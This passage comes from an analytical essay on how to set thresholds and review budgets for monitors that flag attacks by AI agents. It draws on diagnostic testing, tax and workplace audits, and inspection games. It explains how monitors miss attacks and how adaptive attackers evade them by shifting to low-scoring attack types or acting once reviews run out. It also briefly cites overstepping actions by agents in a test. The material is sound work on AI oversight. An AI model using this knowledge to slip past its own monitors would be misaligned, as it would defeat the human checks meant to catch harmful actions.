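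When students had to look for two letters but only one appeared in the planted cases, they became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain this. A company that planted only obvious data thefts might therefore make its reviewers better at spotting data thefts but not other attacks. Feedback extended the benefit to a letter that appeared in only a fifth of the planted cases, so the company should tell reviewers about the planted attacks they miss.

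Reading planted cases also takes time. In those two experiments, planted cases made up a quarter of what the students saw. If a quarter of the company's 10,000 reviews went to planted attacks, only 7,500 would be left for real flags, and the monitor would flag 7.6 attacks instead of 9.2. Even if the catch rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, the company would stop 5.7 attacks a month instead of 6.3. To break even, it would have to get the same improvement while using no more than about a seventh of its reviews for planted cases.

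Chen and Howe compared two ways of spending the same reading time. In one, two people read every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each real image and spent the time saved on planted cases, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. With letters as targets, planting led to more hits and probably more false alarms, with weak evidence of a higher d′. With fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Only seven pairs of first readers took part, none of them radiologists, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

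Whether planting is worthwhile therefore depends on how easily reviewers can tell an attack from ordinary work. In the letter searches, lower thresholds had almost no downside. But if the company's reviewers raised false alarms on 20% of flags, they would send about 2,000 harmless actions a month to the fuller check. Those checks would use the equivalent of 40,000 reviews, four times the whole review budget.

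A simpler remedy is to let people change their answers. Fleck and Mitroff showed in 2007 that many misses were hasty responses that people corrected when they had the chance. As Chen and Howe point out, this didn't work in harder searches, so it is more likely to help with slips than with attacks that look like normal work.

### Better-chosen inspections

Public inspectors have long faced a choice between doing more inspections and targeting them better. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

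Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied an OSHA programme that targeted dangerous workplaces and chose some of its inspections at random. This let them separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons for making it. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

They then used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA would have prevented by choosing workplaces in other ways. It could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the workplaces where it could expect to prevent the most. Choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well. This gain comes from better prediction with the same budget, even though the existing programme already focused on dangerous workplaces. To match it with more inspections,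 OSHA would need up to twice as many, even if each additional inspection prevented as many injuries as the average one.

In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues (2024) studied the tax returns of Italian sole proprietors, about 2% of which are audited. They trained a model on 161,940 audited returns to predict how much tax an audit would find, and tested it on 40,553 others. The model was a weak predictor by the usual standards, explaining only 13% of the variation in detected evasion and 8% in the amount recovered.

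It could still improve the choice of audits. Battaglini and colleagues used it to pick the least promising tenth of the audits the agency carried out within three years of a return, and tried three changes.

| Change to the least promising tenth | Evasion detected | Tax recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | −3.1% | −2.8% |
| Replace them with average audits | +6.5% | +7.4% |
| Replace them with the most promising later audits | +39% | +29% |

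The two replacement policies keep the number of audits the same, so the whole gain comes from better selection. The 39% implies that each of the best replacements would detect about four times as much evasion as an average audit.

The evidence for those replacements is less direct than the evidence for dropping audits, because nobody knows what an audit of an unaudited return would have found. Battaglini and colleagues therefore chose replacements from returns that were available at the time but that the agency audited only in the fourth or fifth year. If the agency had some unrecorded reason to go back to these taxpayers, such as a tip-off, the model would get credit for information it didn't have. The 6.5% figure is more cautious because it requires only that replacements be as good as the average audit.

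In the Italian data, better selection is also worth far more than a different threshold. An audit costs the agency about €1,700, and the least promising 9% of audits recover less than that on average. Following the slope rule and stopping at the break-even point would save about €1.3 million a year after allowing for lost revenue. Replacing the least promising tenth with the best later audits would recover about €28 million more a year. Like the company at its 1% budget, the agency is already close to a sensible number of audits, so changing the threshold adds comparatively little.

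### Larger budgets and deterrence

American tax audits provide evidence on the size of the budget. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) combines audit records with the tax agency's internal accounts. Each dollar spent on in-person audits initially brought in $2.17 on average. Wages for the time auditors spent directly on audits made up only about a fifth of the full cost, so an organisation that counts only reading time could badly underestimate the cost of its reviews.

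Boning and colleagues used a 40% fall in audit rates between the tax years 2010 and 2014 to estimate what additional audits would bring in. Revenue per hour of auditing stayed about the same, but it should have risen if the agency had cut its least productive audits first. The lost audits were therefore roughly as productive as those that remained. Restoring them would cost less than average per audit, because about 27% of costs are fixed. An additional dollar spent auditing taxpayers in the bottom half of incomes would bring in $1.31, compared with an average of $0.96. For the top 1%, it would bring in $5.82, compared with $4.25.

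These gains come from a larger budget. They are unusually good because, under its guidelines, the agency balances expected revenue with several other aims when choosing audits. But the company's reviewers read the most suspicious actions first, so each additional review finds less than the one before.

Audits also lead people to pay more tax in later years. Using randomly assigned audits, Boning and colleagues found that this increase lasted at least 14 years and was worth, in present value, 3.2 times what the audit itself brought in. With this later tax included, a dollar spent on additional audits returns slightly more than $5 in the bottom half of incomes and nearly $13 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Moving a dollar from the lower group to the higher one would therefore more than double its return.

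The deterrent effect was similar across incomes, at least up to the top 1%, where the estimates are imprecise. It therefore matters little for choosing whom to audit, but a lot for deciding how many audits are worthwhile. Audits of people in the bottom half of the income distribution lose money on average if the agency counts only the first payment, but are clearly profitable once it counts later ones. The estimate doesn't include any additional effect on people who hear about audits but aren't audited themselves.

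If preventing later attacks also made each of the company's catches worth 4.2 times as much, the best number of reviews would rise from 2,530 a month to about 86,000, assuming that reviewers recognise every attack. But an AI agent, unlike an audited taxpayer, may not remember its last task. A catch prevents later attacks only if someone uses it to retrain the agent, close the gap that the attack exploited or block whoever sent the instructions.

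## What can be measured when attacks are rare

The calculations so far assume that the company faces 100 attacks a month and has a monitor with a d′ of exactly 1. A real company would know neither figure. It would have records of millions of harmless actions and perhaps a few dozen confirmed attacks. It could set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate using only the harmless actions, but it would need examples of attacks to show that one monitor is better than another or that a threshold is the best one.

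### How many examples each question takes

Suppose the company wants a false positive rate F of 0.1% and tries out a threshold on n harmless actions. The number of flags varies by chance, and for small F

relative standard error ≈ 1 ÷ √(n × F)

A sample of 10,000 harmless actions should produce about 10 flags, enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about ±32%. A sample of 100,000 narrows that to about ±10%. Even the rougher estimate is useful, because a 32% error in the rate misplaces the threshold by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The actions don't need to be labeled, because attacks are so rare that ordinary traffic can stand in for a harmless sample.

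Comparing monitors is much harder. To tell a recall of R₁ from a recall of R₂ when each monitor reads its own sample of attacks,

attacks per monitor = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [R₁(1 − R₁) + R₂(1 − R₂)] ÷ (R₂ − R₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference if there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Distinguishing a recall of 70% from one of 80% requires about 290 attacks per monitor, or 580 in total.

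Many improvements worth paying for are too small to verify. At the company's 1% budget, raising d′ from 1 to 1.5 lifts recall from 9% to 20%, and confirming that gain takes about 150 attacks per monitor. Raising d′ from 1 to 1.1 would be worth nearly £9,000 a month if each caught attack is worth £5,000, but confirming it would take about 4,600 attacks per monitor. That is almost four years' worth of the company's attacks, even if it found every one.

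Testing both monitors on the same attacks reduces the number needed. An attack that both catch or both miss doesn't help to show which is better, so only the disagreements count. If D is the share of attacks on which the monitors disagree,

attacks needed = [1.96 × √D + 0.84 × √(D − (R₂ − R₁)²)]² ÷ (R₂ − R₁)²

| Comparison of 70% with 80% recall | Attacks needed in total |
|---|---|
| Separate attacks for each monitor | 580 |
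| Same attacks, unrelated misses | 300 |
| Same attacks, new monitor loses 3 of every 100 that the old one caught or missed | 120 |
| Same attacks, new monitor loses none | 80 |

The saving is greatest when the new monitor is a revision of the old one. In Apollo's test of auto mode, for example, the revised monitor missed only about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

Finding the best threshold also requires examples of attacks. At the company's current threshold, the least suspicious flagged action has a 1 in 1,610 chance of being an attack, and a review breaks even at 1 in 1,000. To tell those two rates apart at the same error levels, reviewers would have to read about 48,000 actions with scores close to the threshold, which would take nearly five months. The company will probably have to calculate its best threshold from assumptions and rely on the flat maximum to limit the loss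 from small errors.

### A guarantee on false alarms

Some monitors need a firm limit on false alarms. If a flag stops an agent immediately, as in auto mode, the company has to fix the threshold before it sees the month's scores. The obvious choice, a threshold that gives exactly the permitted rate on past data, can exceed the limit on new data. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) tested this method on 1,000 simulated data sets with a limit of 5%, and the true rate exceeded the limit in about half of them.

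Neyman–Pearson classification aims for the fewest misses while keeping the false positive rate below a limit α. Tong and colleagues' method guarantees the limit with high probability for any monitor that produces scores. It sets aside n harmless scores that played no part in training, sorts them from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold. The true rate can exceed α only if at least k of the n scores fall below the level that a share α of harmless actions exceed. The chance of that is at most

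Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The method picks the smallest k that brings this chance down to an accepted risk δ. It assumes nothing about the shape of the scores. Even the highest score fails with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the method needs

n ≥ ln(δ) ÷ ln(1 − α)

For 95% confidence, that is 59 harmless scores at a limit of 5% and about 3,000 at a limit of 0.1%.

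The guarantee lowers recall, but more harmless data reduces the loss. With 10,000 harmless scores and a limit of 0.1%, only 4 scores can exceed the threshold, even though 0.1% of them is 10. The company's monitor would then flag about 1.1 attacks a month. With 100,000 scores, 83 can exceed the threshold and the monitor would flag about 1.6 attacks a month, close to the 1.8 it would flag if the company knew the exact threshold.

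Tong and colleagues point out that the method requires independent scores from an unchanging source, but an agent's actions within one task tend to be similar. If each task has 50 actions and flags within a task have a correlation of 0.1, then 10,000 actions provide about as much information as 1,700 independent ones. That is too few for any guarantee at 0.1%, so the company should sample from many tasks.

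The same method can limit misses instead, but then it must set aside scores from attacks. Tong and colleagues tried this on forecasts of state-led mass killings, with 60 onsets among 6,365 observations. Their results suggested that a forecaster who accepted false alarms in up to 40% of cases without an onset could be 90% sure of missing no more than about 20% of onsets. At a false positive rate of 40%, the company's reviewers would have far more alerts than they could handle.

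### Test attacks that are easier than real ones

Developers who lack real attacks write or generate their own. Medical researchers had a similar problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests on unusually clear cases. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a test can look more accurate than it is if a study includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which researchers now call spectrum bias. One of their examples was carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for cancer that seemed promising at first but later proved disappointing.

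*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates the effect with an invented test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds 97% recall and a 3% false positive rate. In the general population, the same test has 72% recall and an 8% false positive rate. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ falls from 3.8 to 2.0 because the first study left out most of the people near the borderline, where tests make most of their errors.

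Real studies show a large effect too. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) cites a review by Lijmer and others of 184 studies. In that review, studies that recruited sick and healthy people separately overstated accuracy threefold, measured as the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. For a test with a d′ of 2, tripling that ratio is like adding 0.6 to d′, about as much as auto mode's second stage seemed to add.

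A company can avoid half of this problem by using its own traffic as the harmless sample. Realistic attacks are harder to produce. Pramod and colleagues use a language model to generate the harmful conversations in their benchmark. They expect such results to overestimate real safety because real adversaries can be more inventive.

Test attacks that are easier to catch than real ones can make an upgrade look more or less valuable than it is. Suppose an upgrade adds 0.5 to d′ for all attacks. On real attacks, this raises the company's recall from 9% to 20%, a gain of 11 points. If the test attacks score one standard deviation higher than real ones, recall in the test rises from 37% to 57%, and the gain looks nearly twice as large. If they score three standard deviations higher, recall rises from 95% to 98%, a gain of only 3 points.

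The same error also leads to the wrong threshold. A company that believed its d′ was 2 when it was actually 1 would review about 15,700 actions a month and lose about 3,300 review-costs instead of gaining 1,035.

Test attacks can also be harder than real ones. Apollo's may have been, because it designed them to find weaknesses. Results on synthetic attacks are therefore better evidence of which monitor is stronger than of how much stronger it is. Even the ranking can be wrong if one monitor is good at recognising attacks in the style of the test.

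### Audits that check only flagged actions

Attacks caught in real use are realistic, but the company finds them by reading what the monitor flags. If its reviewers recognise every attack they read, they find 9 a month, all of which the monitor flagged. Recall measured on those 9 is therefore 100%, although the true recall is 9%.

This is verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects who gets a definitive check. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among people with biopsies, the scan's recall is 50 out of 55, or 91%.

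Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that scales up the biopsy results in each group to the full group. The abnormal group should contain 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers and the normal group 400 × 5/40 = 50. Corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. The correction assumes that, within each group, the people who had a biopsy are typical of the rest.

*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the share of positive results that are correct remains unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked. The company can therefore trust its finding from flagged-only audits that about 0.09% of flags are attacks, but it has no audited unflagged cases from which to estimate how many attacks it missed. The 52 overstepping actions in Anthropic's test have a related weakness. They came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later,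 so they don't include actions that nobody noticed.

Checking a few unflagged cases may not be enough to fix this. In Cronin and Vickers' example, if the 40 normal scans had included one cancer instead of two, corrected recall would have been 87% instead of 77%. With no cancers, it would have been 100%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive check. The true area under the ROC curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of 100 people, all of them checked, would have been about as precise.

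### Random audits of unflagged actions

The company's monitor passes 990,000 actions a month, of which 91, or 1 in 10,900, are attacks. The table shows what reviewers would learn from reading a random sample of the passed actions. The last column gives the largest number of missed attacks still plausible, at 95% confidence, if reviewers find none in the sample.

| Unflagged actions reviewed | Attacks expected | Chance of finding none | Missed attacks a month still plausible |
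|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 91% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 40% | 300 |
| 33,000 | 3 | 5% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 9 | 0.01% | 30 |

An audit of 1,000 unflagged actions will probably find no attacks, which is consistent with any recall from 0.3% to 100%. If it finds one attack, scaling up gives an estimate of 990 missed attacks, eleven times the true number. To show that the monitor catches at least half of all attacks, reviewers would have to read about 320,000 unflagged actions without finding an attack.

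Small audits can reveal large failures, such as an agent stuck repeating a harmful step or a monitor that has stopped scoring one kind of file. If such a failure made 1 in 200 unflagged actions an attack, an audit of 1,000 unflagged actions would almost certainly find some. Taking those 1,000 reviews from the least suspicious flags would mean the company catches about 0.6 fewer attacks a month, which is a small loss for ruling out a failure this large.

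In medicine, such audits can find many more missed cases because the condition is often common. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 2,950 men had prostate biopsies although their level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker, had stayed at or below the usual cut-off. About 15% of them, or roughly 440 men, had cancer. To find as many missed attacks, the company would have to read 4.8 million unflagged actions.

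Reviewers can find more attacks by concentrating on actions that score just below the threshold. Among the 10,000 actions with the next-highest scores, about 1 in 1,900 is an attack, six times the rate in a random sample. The company can correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. But attacks that the monitor scores like ordinary work will be as hard to find as before, and these are the attacks for which a better monitor is most needed.

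### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Performance can also differ between places and change over time. Hospitals have learned this from software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Epic had reported areas under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. These rates imply a d′ of about 0.5, compared with 1.0 to 1.3 for Epic's figures. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because finding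 80% of cases would have meant alerts for about 63% of patients without sepsis.

This was mainly a failure of the original evaluation, not a decline over time. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a doctor intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors recognised, at the time they recognised them.

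The performance of a deployed sepsis model may have changed, or drifted, when the pandemic began. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained. A higher threshold would have restored the old workload. But the study didn't measure accuracy, and more of the alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

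Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in four health systems. The table compares the two versions at the same recall, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

| Health system | Score that finds 60% of cases | False positive rate | d′ |
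|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 1.2 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 1.4 |
| Emory | 37 | 6% | 1.8 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 2.0 |

If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would find far fewer than 60% of cases. A local threshold would correct that, but Michigan would still have four times MetroHealth's false positive rate at the same recall. Replacing the model improved discrimination, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

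These figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan they made up 30% of cases. If we count them as misses, recall there falls from 60% to 42%, and changing the threshold wouldn't catch them. The study also counted sepsis only in patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out any cases that doctors never treated.

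Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 hospital visits without showing doctors the scores, so the alerts couldn't affect the diagnoses. They found no drift over about six months. The area under the curve was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That range is nearly as wide as the one between the four health systems. A company should therefore settle on one definition of an attack before comparing monitors, or it could mistake a change in definition for a change in the monitor.

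Ordering a lactate test is an early sign that doctors suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues used the training definition and only scores from before that order, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A similar restriction in the four-system study lowered it by at most 0.02 at any site, so it is still unclear how much the model adds to doctors' own suspicions.

### Which failures a new threshold can repair

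If misses have risen and false alarms have fallen, or the reverse, the operating point may have moved along the ROC curve, and a new threshold can move it back. If both have risen, discrimination has fallen. In *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 was less accurate on those from 2017–2019. In every 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89. A new threshold could reduce either error, but only by increasing the other.

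The company can seldom apply this test because it can count false alarms but not missed attacks. Suppose a new generation of agents raises the scores of all actions, including attacks, by half a standard deviation. Flags would rise from 10,000 to 33,900 a month, and raising the threshold by half a standard deviation would restore both the old workload and the old recall.

If the new agents raise only the harmless scores, perhaps because they do less familiar work, flags again rise to 33,900, and the same correction brings them back to 10,000. But d′ has fallen to 0.5, and the monitor flags 3.4 attacks a month instead of 9.2. The flag count is the same in both cases, and reviewers who recognised every attack would need nearly two months to tell the cases apart at the usual error levels.

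Watching the monitor's inputs can give an earlier warning, but it doesn't show the cause. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (2025) reports that hospital data shifted when the number of certain blood tests changed, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. A data shift is a reason to check the monitor, but doing so still requires known cases.

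Changes that affect only attacks are the hardest to notice. The company would notice a 10% rise in its false positive rate after about three days of flags. If a new kind of attack scored lower and halved recall, the number of flags would hardly change. Reviewers would find about 5 attacks a month instead of 9, and the company would need about three months to be reasonably sure the drop wasn't chance. Even then, it couldn't tell whether its monitor was missing more attacks or there were fewer to find.

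## When attackers respond to the monitor

Attackers, unlike diseases, may respond when a company changes its monitoring. They may attack less, move to places that reviewers rarely check, or choose attacks that look more like ordinary work. The base rate and d′, which the calculations so far have taken as given, then depend partly on the company's decisions.

Game theorists call this an inspection game. An inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following rules they could gain by breaking, as in arms control, tax auditing or fare evasion. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) puts deterrence first among the inspector's aims, with detection mattering if deterrence fails.

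### How likely detection has to be

Suppose an attacker gains g from an undetected attack and loses L if caught. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected gain from attacking is

(1 − p) × g − p × L

This is negative, so the attack isn't worth trying, when

p > g ÷ (g + L)

The company flags 9.2% of attacks, so even with perfect reviewers it deters only people who would lose at least about ten times as much if caught as they would gain if they succeeded. If the loss equals the gain, the company has to catch half of all attacks to deter them. Even with perfect reviewers, that means setting the threshold at the average attack score, where the false positive rate is 1 − Φ(d′).

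The table shows what this requires if all 100 attacks a month come from people who would stop, and if preventing an attack is worth 1,000 reviews, the same as catching one.

| d′ | Harmless actions flagged | Reviews a month | Net benefit if all 100 attacks stop | Best net benefit if attackers don't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 159,000 | −59,000 | +1,035 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 22,800 | +77,000 | +28,200 |
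| 3 | 0.13% | 1,350 | +98,600 | +65,000 |

With the present monitor, deterring attacks costs more than the attacks themselves. With d′ = 2, deterrence is well worth the cost, but it requires more than twice the current audit budget. The company would need a d′ of about 2.33 to reach 50% within that budget.

Heavier penalties reduce the detection rate needed to deter attackers. If attackers stood to lose nine times what they gain, a 10% chance of being caught would be enough, which the present monitor could achieve with about 11,300 reviews a month. Poor reviewing means the monitor must flag more actions. If reviewers recognise only 70% of the attacks they read, catching 50% of attacks requires flagging 33% of harmless actions at d′ = 1 and 7.6% at d′ = 2. If they recognise fewer than half, no threshold reaches the 50% target.

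### Attacks may be rare because of the monitoring

The company may not want to keep reading flags once attacks have become rare. If attackers expect it to stop, they will start again. If attacks then become common enough for every flag to be worth reading, the company reads them all and attacking stops paying. The attack rate settles where a flag just pays for its review:

base rate ≈ (c ÷ V) × (false positive rate ÷ recall)

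With a 50% target, the attack rate is about 318 per million actions at d′ = 1, 46 at d′ = 2 and 3 at d′ = 3. In all three cases, 1 flag in 1,000 is an attack, because that is the break-even point. A better monitor reduces attacks here without raising the share of flags that are attacks, so a company that judged the upgrade by that share would see no improvement.

The company does better if it can commit to reading every flag. *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory* (van Binsbergen and Marx, 2007) describes a textbook case in which a firm checks whether a worker is shirking. If both choose at the same time, the worker sometimes shirks. If the firm first commits to checking slightly more often than the break-even rate, the worker never does. For the company with d′ = 2, the only cost under commitment would be that of 22,800 reviews, compared with a total of about 46,000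 for attacks and reviews without it.

Such a commitment is hard to keep because successful deterrence makes the monitoring look wasteful. Reviewers would read 22,800 flags a month and find no attacks, and a manager who applied the slope rule to the observed base rate would cut the budget. To judge the monitoring's value, the company would need to know how many attacks would occur without it, which it can't learn from its records.

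### When a detector makes things worse

Economists have applied this game to intrusion detection systems. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005) found in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* that a detector benefits a firm only if its recall is above a critical level, which depends on what hackers gain and lose. They attribute the benefit to deterrence rather than to better detection itself.

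*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) shows that, in a closely related model, the critical level of recall is exactly g/(g + L). Users decide whether to hack, and the firm decides what share of flagged and unflagged users to investigate. Without a detector, the firm investigates users at random, and hacking settles at the rate where an investigation just breaks even. If recall is above the critical level, investigating flagged users is enough to deter hacking, so the hacking rate falls. If recall is below it, the firm must also investigate some unflagged users. Unflagged users are less likely than average to be hackers, so investigating them is worthwhile only when hacking is more common overall, and the hacking rate rises.

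The next table applies their formulas to the company, with a critical level of 50% and no limit on reviews. Without a monitor, 1,000 of every million actions would be attacks.

| d′ | Attacks per million, recall just under 50% | Attacks per million, recall of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,680 | 318 |
| 2 | 1,950 | 46 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 3 |

The threshold determines whether the monitor helps or harms, and discrimination determines by how much. A better monitor with its threshold slightly too high does more harm than a weak one, because it leaves fewer attacks among the unflagged actions. *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2002), an earlier version of the 2005 research, also found that better detectors did more damage to firms in the harmful range, though fewer firms fell into that range.

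In Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu's model, the firm's best setting has a recall of exactly g/(g + L), whatever the detector's quality. A better detector reaches that recall with fewer false alarms. Their ROC curve is recall = (false positive rate)^r, where a lower r means a better detector. At 50% recall, the false positive rate is 25% when r is 0.5 and 0.1% when r is 0.1.

Here, a small drop in recall at d′ = 1 multiplies attacks by five, whereas a small error in the threshold makes little difference near the flat maximum of the slope rule. Real attackers differ in what they gain and lose, so attacks would rise more gradually in practice, but aiming somewhat above the estimated level still seems wise.

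The harmful case probably doesn't apply to the company. In the model, a firm without a detector investigates half of all users at random, which limits hacking. The company can review only 1% of actions. Its monitor raises the chance of catching an attack from 1% to 9%, but neither is high enough to deter someone who would be deterred only by a 50% chance of being caught. Even in the model, the extra hacking hurts the firm only if investigations can't recover all the damage or hacking replaces useful activity.

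Deterrence also affects how strict other controls should be. In a numerical example from Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, a firewall used alone should be set to block 55% of illegitimate outsiders, which also blocks 13% of legitimate ones. With a well-configured detector behind it, the firewall should be less strict, blocking 49% of illegitimate outsiders and 10% of legitimate ones. If the settings are wrong, using both a firewall and a detector can be worse than using only one, even when each is worth having alone.

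### Which calculation should set the threshold

*Configuration of Detection Software* (Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2004) compared two ways of setting the threshold for fraud-detection software. The decision-theory method treats the fraud rate as fixed, as the slope rule does, while the game-theory method takes into account how fraudsters will respond. In most circumstances the game-theory threshold cost firms less, because the decision-theory method often set detection too high or too low. When the two thresholds were close and both sides moved at the same time, decision theory did as well or better.

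They also point out that game theory requires estimates of what each user gains and loses, which are harder to get than the rate of fraud. But when attacks are as rare as they are at the company, even the base rate is hard to estimate, so neither method's data is clearly easier to get.

van Binsbergen and Marx dispute part of the argument. They show that the 2004 paper's solution for a firm that moves first isn't quite right, since the firm's best choice leaves the user exactly indifferent rather than strictly deterred. More usefully, they argue that ordinary decision analysis gives the same answer as game theory when the firm moves first, provided the analyst lets the chance of fraud vary with the firm's choice. The company can therefore keep its net-benefit formula and replace the fixed base rate with an estimate of how many attacks would occur at each threshold.

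*Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) extends the objection from thresholds to whole security budgets, because hackers respond to those too.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who tries ten times faces a higher chance of being caught at least once. If the attempts are independent, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.092)^10 = 62%

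That assumes each attempt gives the monitor an independent chance to flag the attacker. Suppose instead that each attacker keeps to one method, and that the monitor never flags half of the attackers' methods and flags the other half 18.4% of the time. The average is still 9.2% per attempt, but the chance of flagging an attacker at least once in ten attempts is only 43%, and more attempts would never raise it above 50%. If the monitor always gives the same result for the same method, the chance stays at 9.2% however many times the attacker tries.

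Whether repetition helps deterrence depends on when the attacker gets the reward. If a theft yields g only after ten successful steps, the attacker has a 62% chance of being caught first, and a loss of about 0.6 times the gain is enough to deter the attempt. If every success yields g immediately, the condition for deterrence is the same as for a single attempt. An attacker who isn't deterred would succeed about ten times, on average, before being caught. At d′ = 2 and the same budget, the average falls to 1.7 successes.

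von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than time periods and learns of a violation only by inspecting at that moment. Suppose there are ten periods, each successful violation earns 1, and being caught costs 1 and ends the game. With no inspections the violator gains 10. The formula reduces this to 4.1 with one inspection and 2.1 with two, if the inspector randomises the timing correctly. With one inspection, the chance of using it in the first period is 1 in 11, and it rises as the remaining periods run out.

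The inspector can follow this schedule without knowing how many violations have already succeeded or how much they earned. If the inspector commits to it, the other party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain, then violates freely once they have run out. The company should therefore keep secret when it has used up the month's reviews.

### Why adaptation lowers d′

A monitor's d′ depends on both the monitor and the attacks it faces. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the person under inspection can manipulate the data. Attackers who learn which attacks fail will favour the others, so the average attack score falls even though the monitor has not changed.

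Suppose half of all attacks are of a kind with d′ = 1.5 and half are of a kind with d′ = 0.5. With 10,000 reviews a month, the company flags about 12% of attacks. If all attackers switch to the harder-to-detect kind, it flags 3.4%. Lowering the threshold could restore the 12%, but would take about 46,500 reviews a month. A monitor that detected the second kind better would avoid the extra reviews, at least until attackers changed again.

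The monitor may still help if the less visible attacks are slower or less damaging. Forcing attackers to use them then reduces the harm and lowers g, which makes the remaining attacks easier to deter.

Attackers can also respond to how the company divides its reviews. If the company spends all its reviews on the high-risk group and attackers could gain as much elsewhere, they would move, and the company would have to make detection equally likely everywhere. It would then use one threshold for all actions and again flag 9 attacks instead of 35. Dividing the budget helps only to the extent that attackers need what the high-risk agents can reach, such as customer data.

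Random review protects against adaptation because an attack's score doesn't affect its chance of selection. If the company picks 1,000 of its 10,000 reviews at random from all actions, every action has at least a 0.1% chance of review, including those the monitor would never flag. That chance is far too low to deter a single attack. Random review is more useful against a long campaign that repeatedly exploits the same weakness in the monitor, since 1,000 harmful actions would have a 63% chance of at least one review. The random reviews also help measure what the monitor misses.

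Random review can't replace a good monitor, however. The company would need about 445,000 random reviews of unflagged actions a month to raise its chance of catching an attack from 9.2% to 50%, nearly three times as many reviews as it would need if it lowered the monitor's threshold instead. But random reviews would still work if d′ collapsed.

### Does deterrence work on AI systems?

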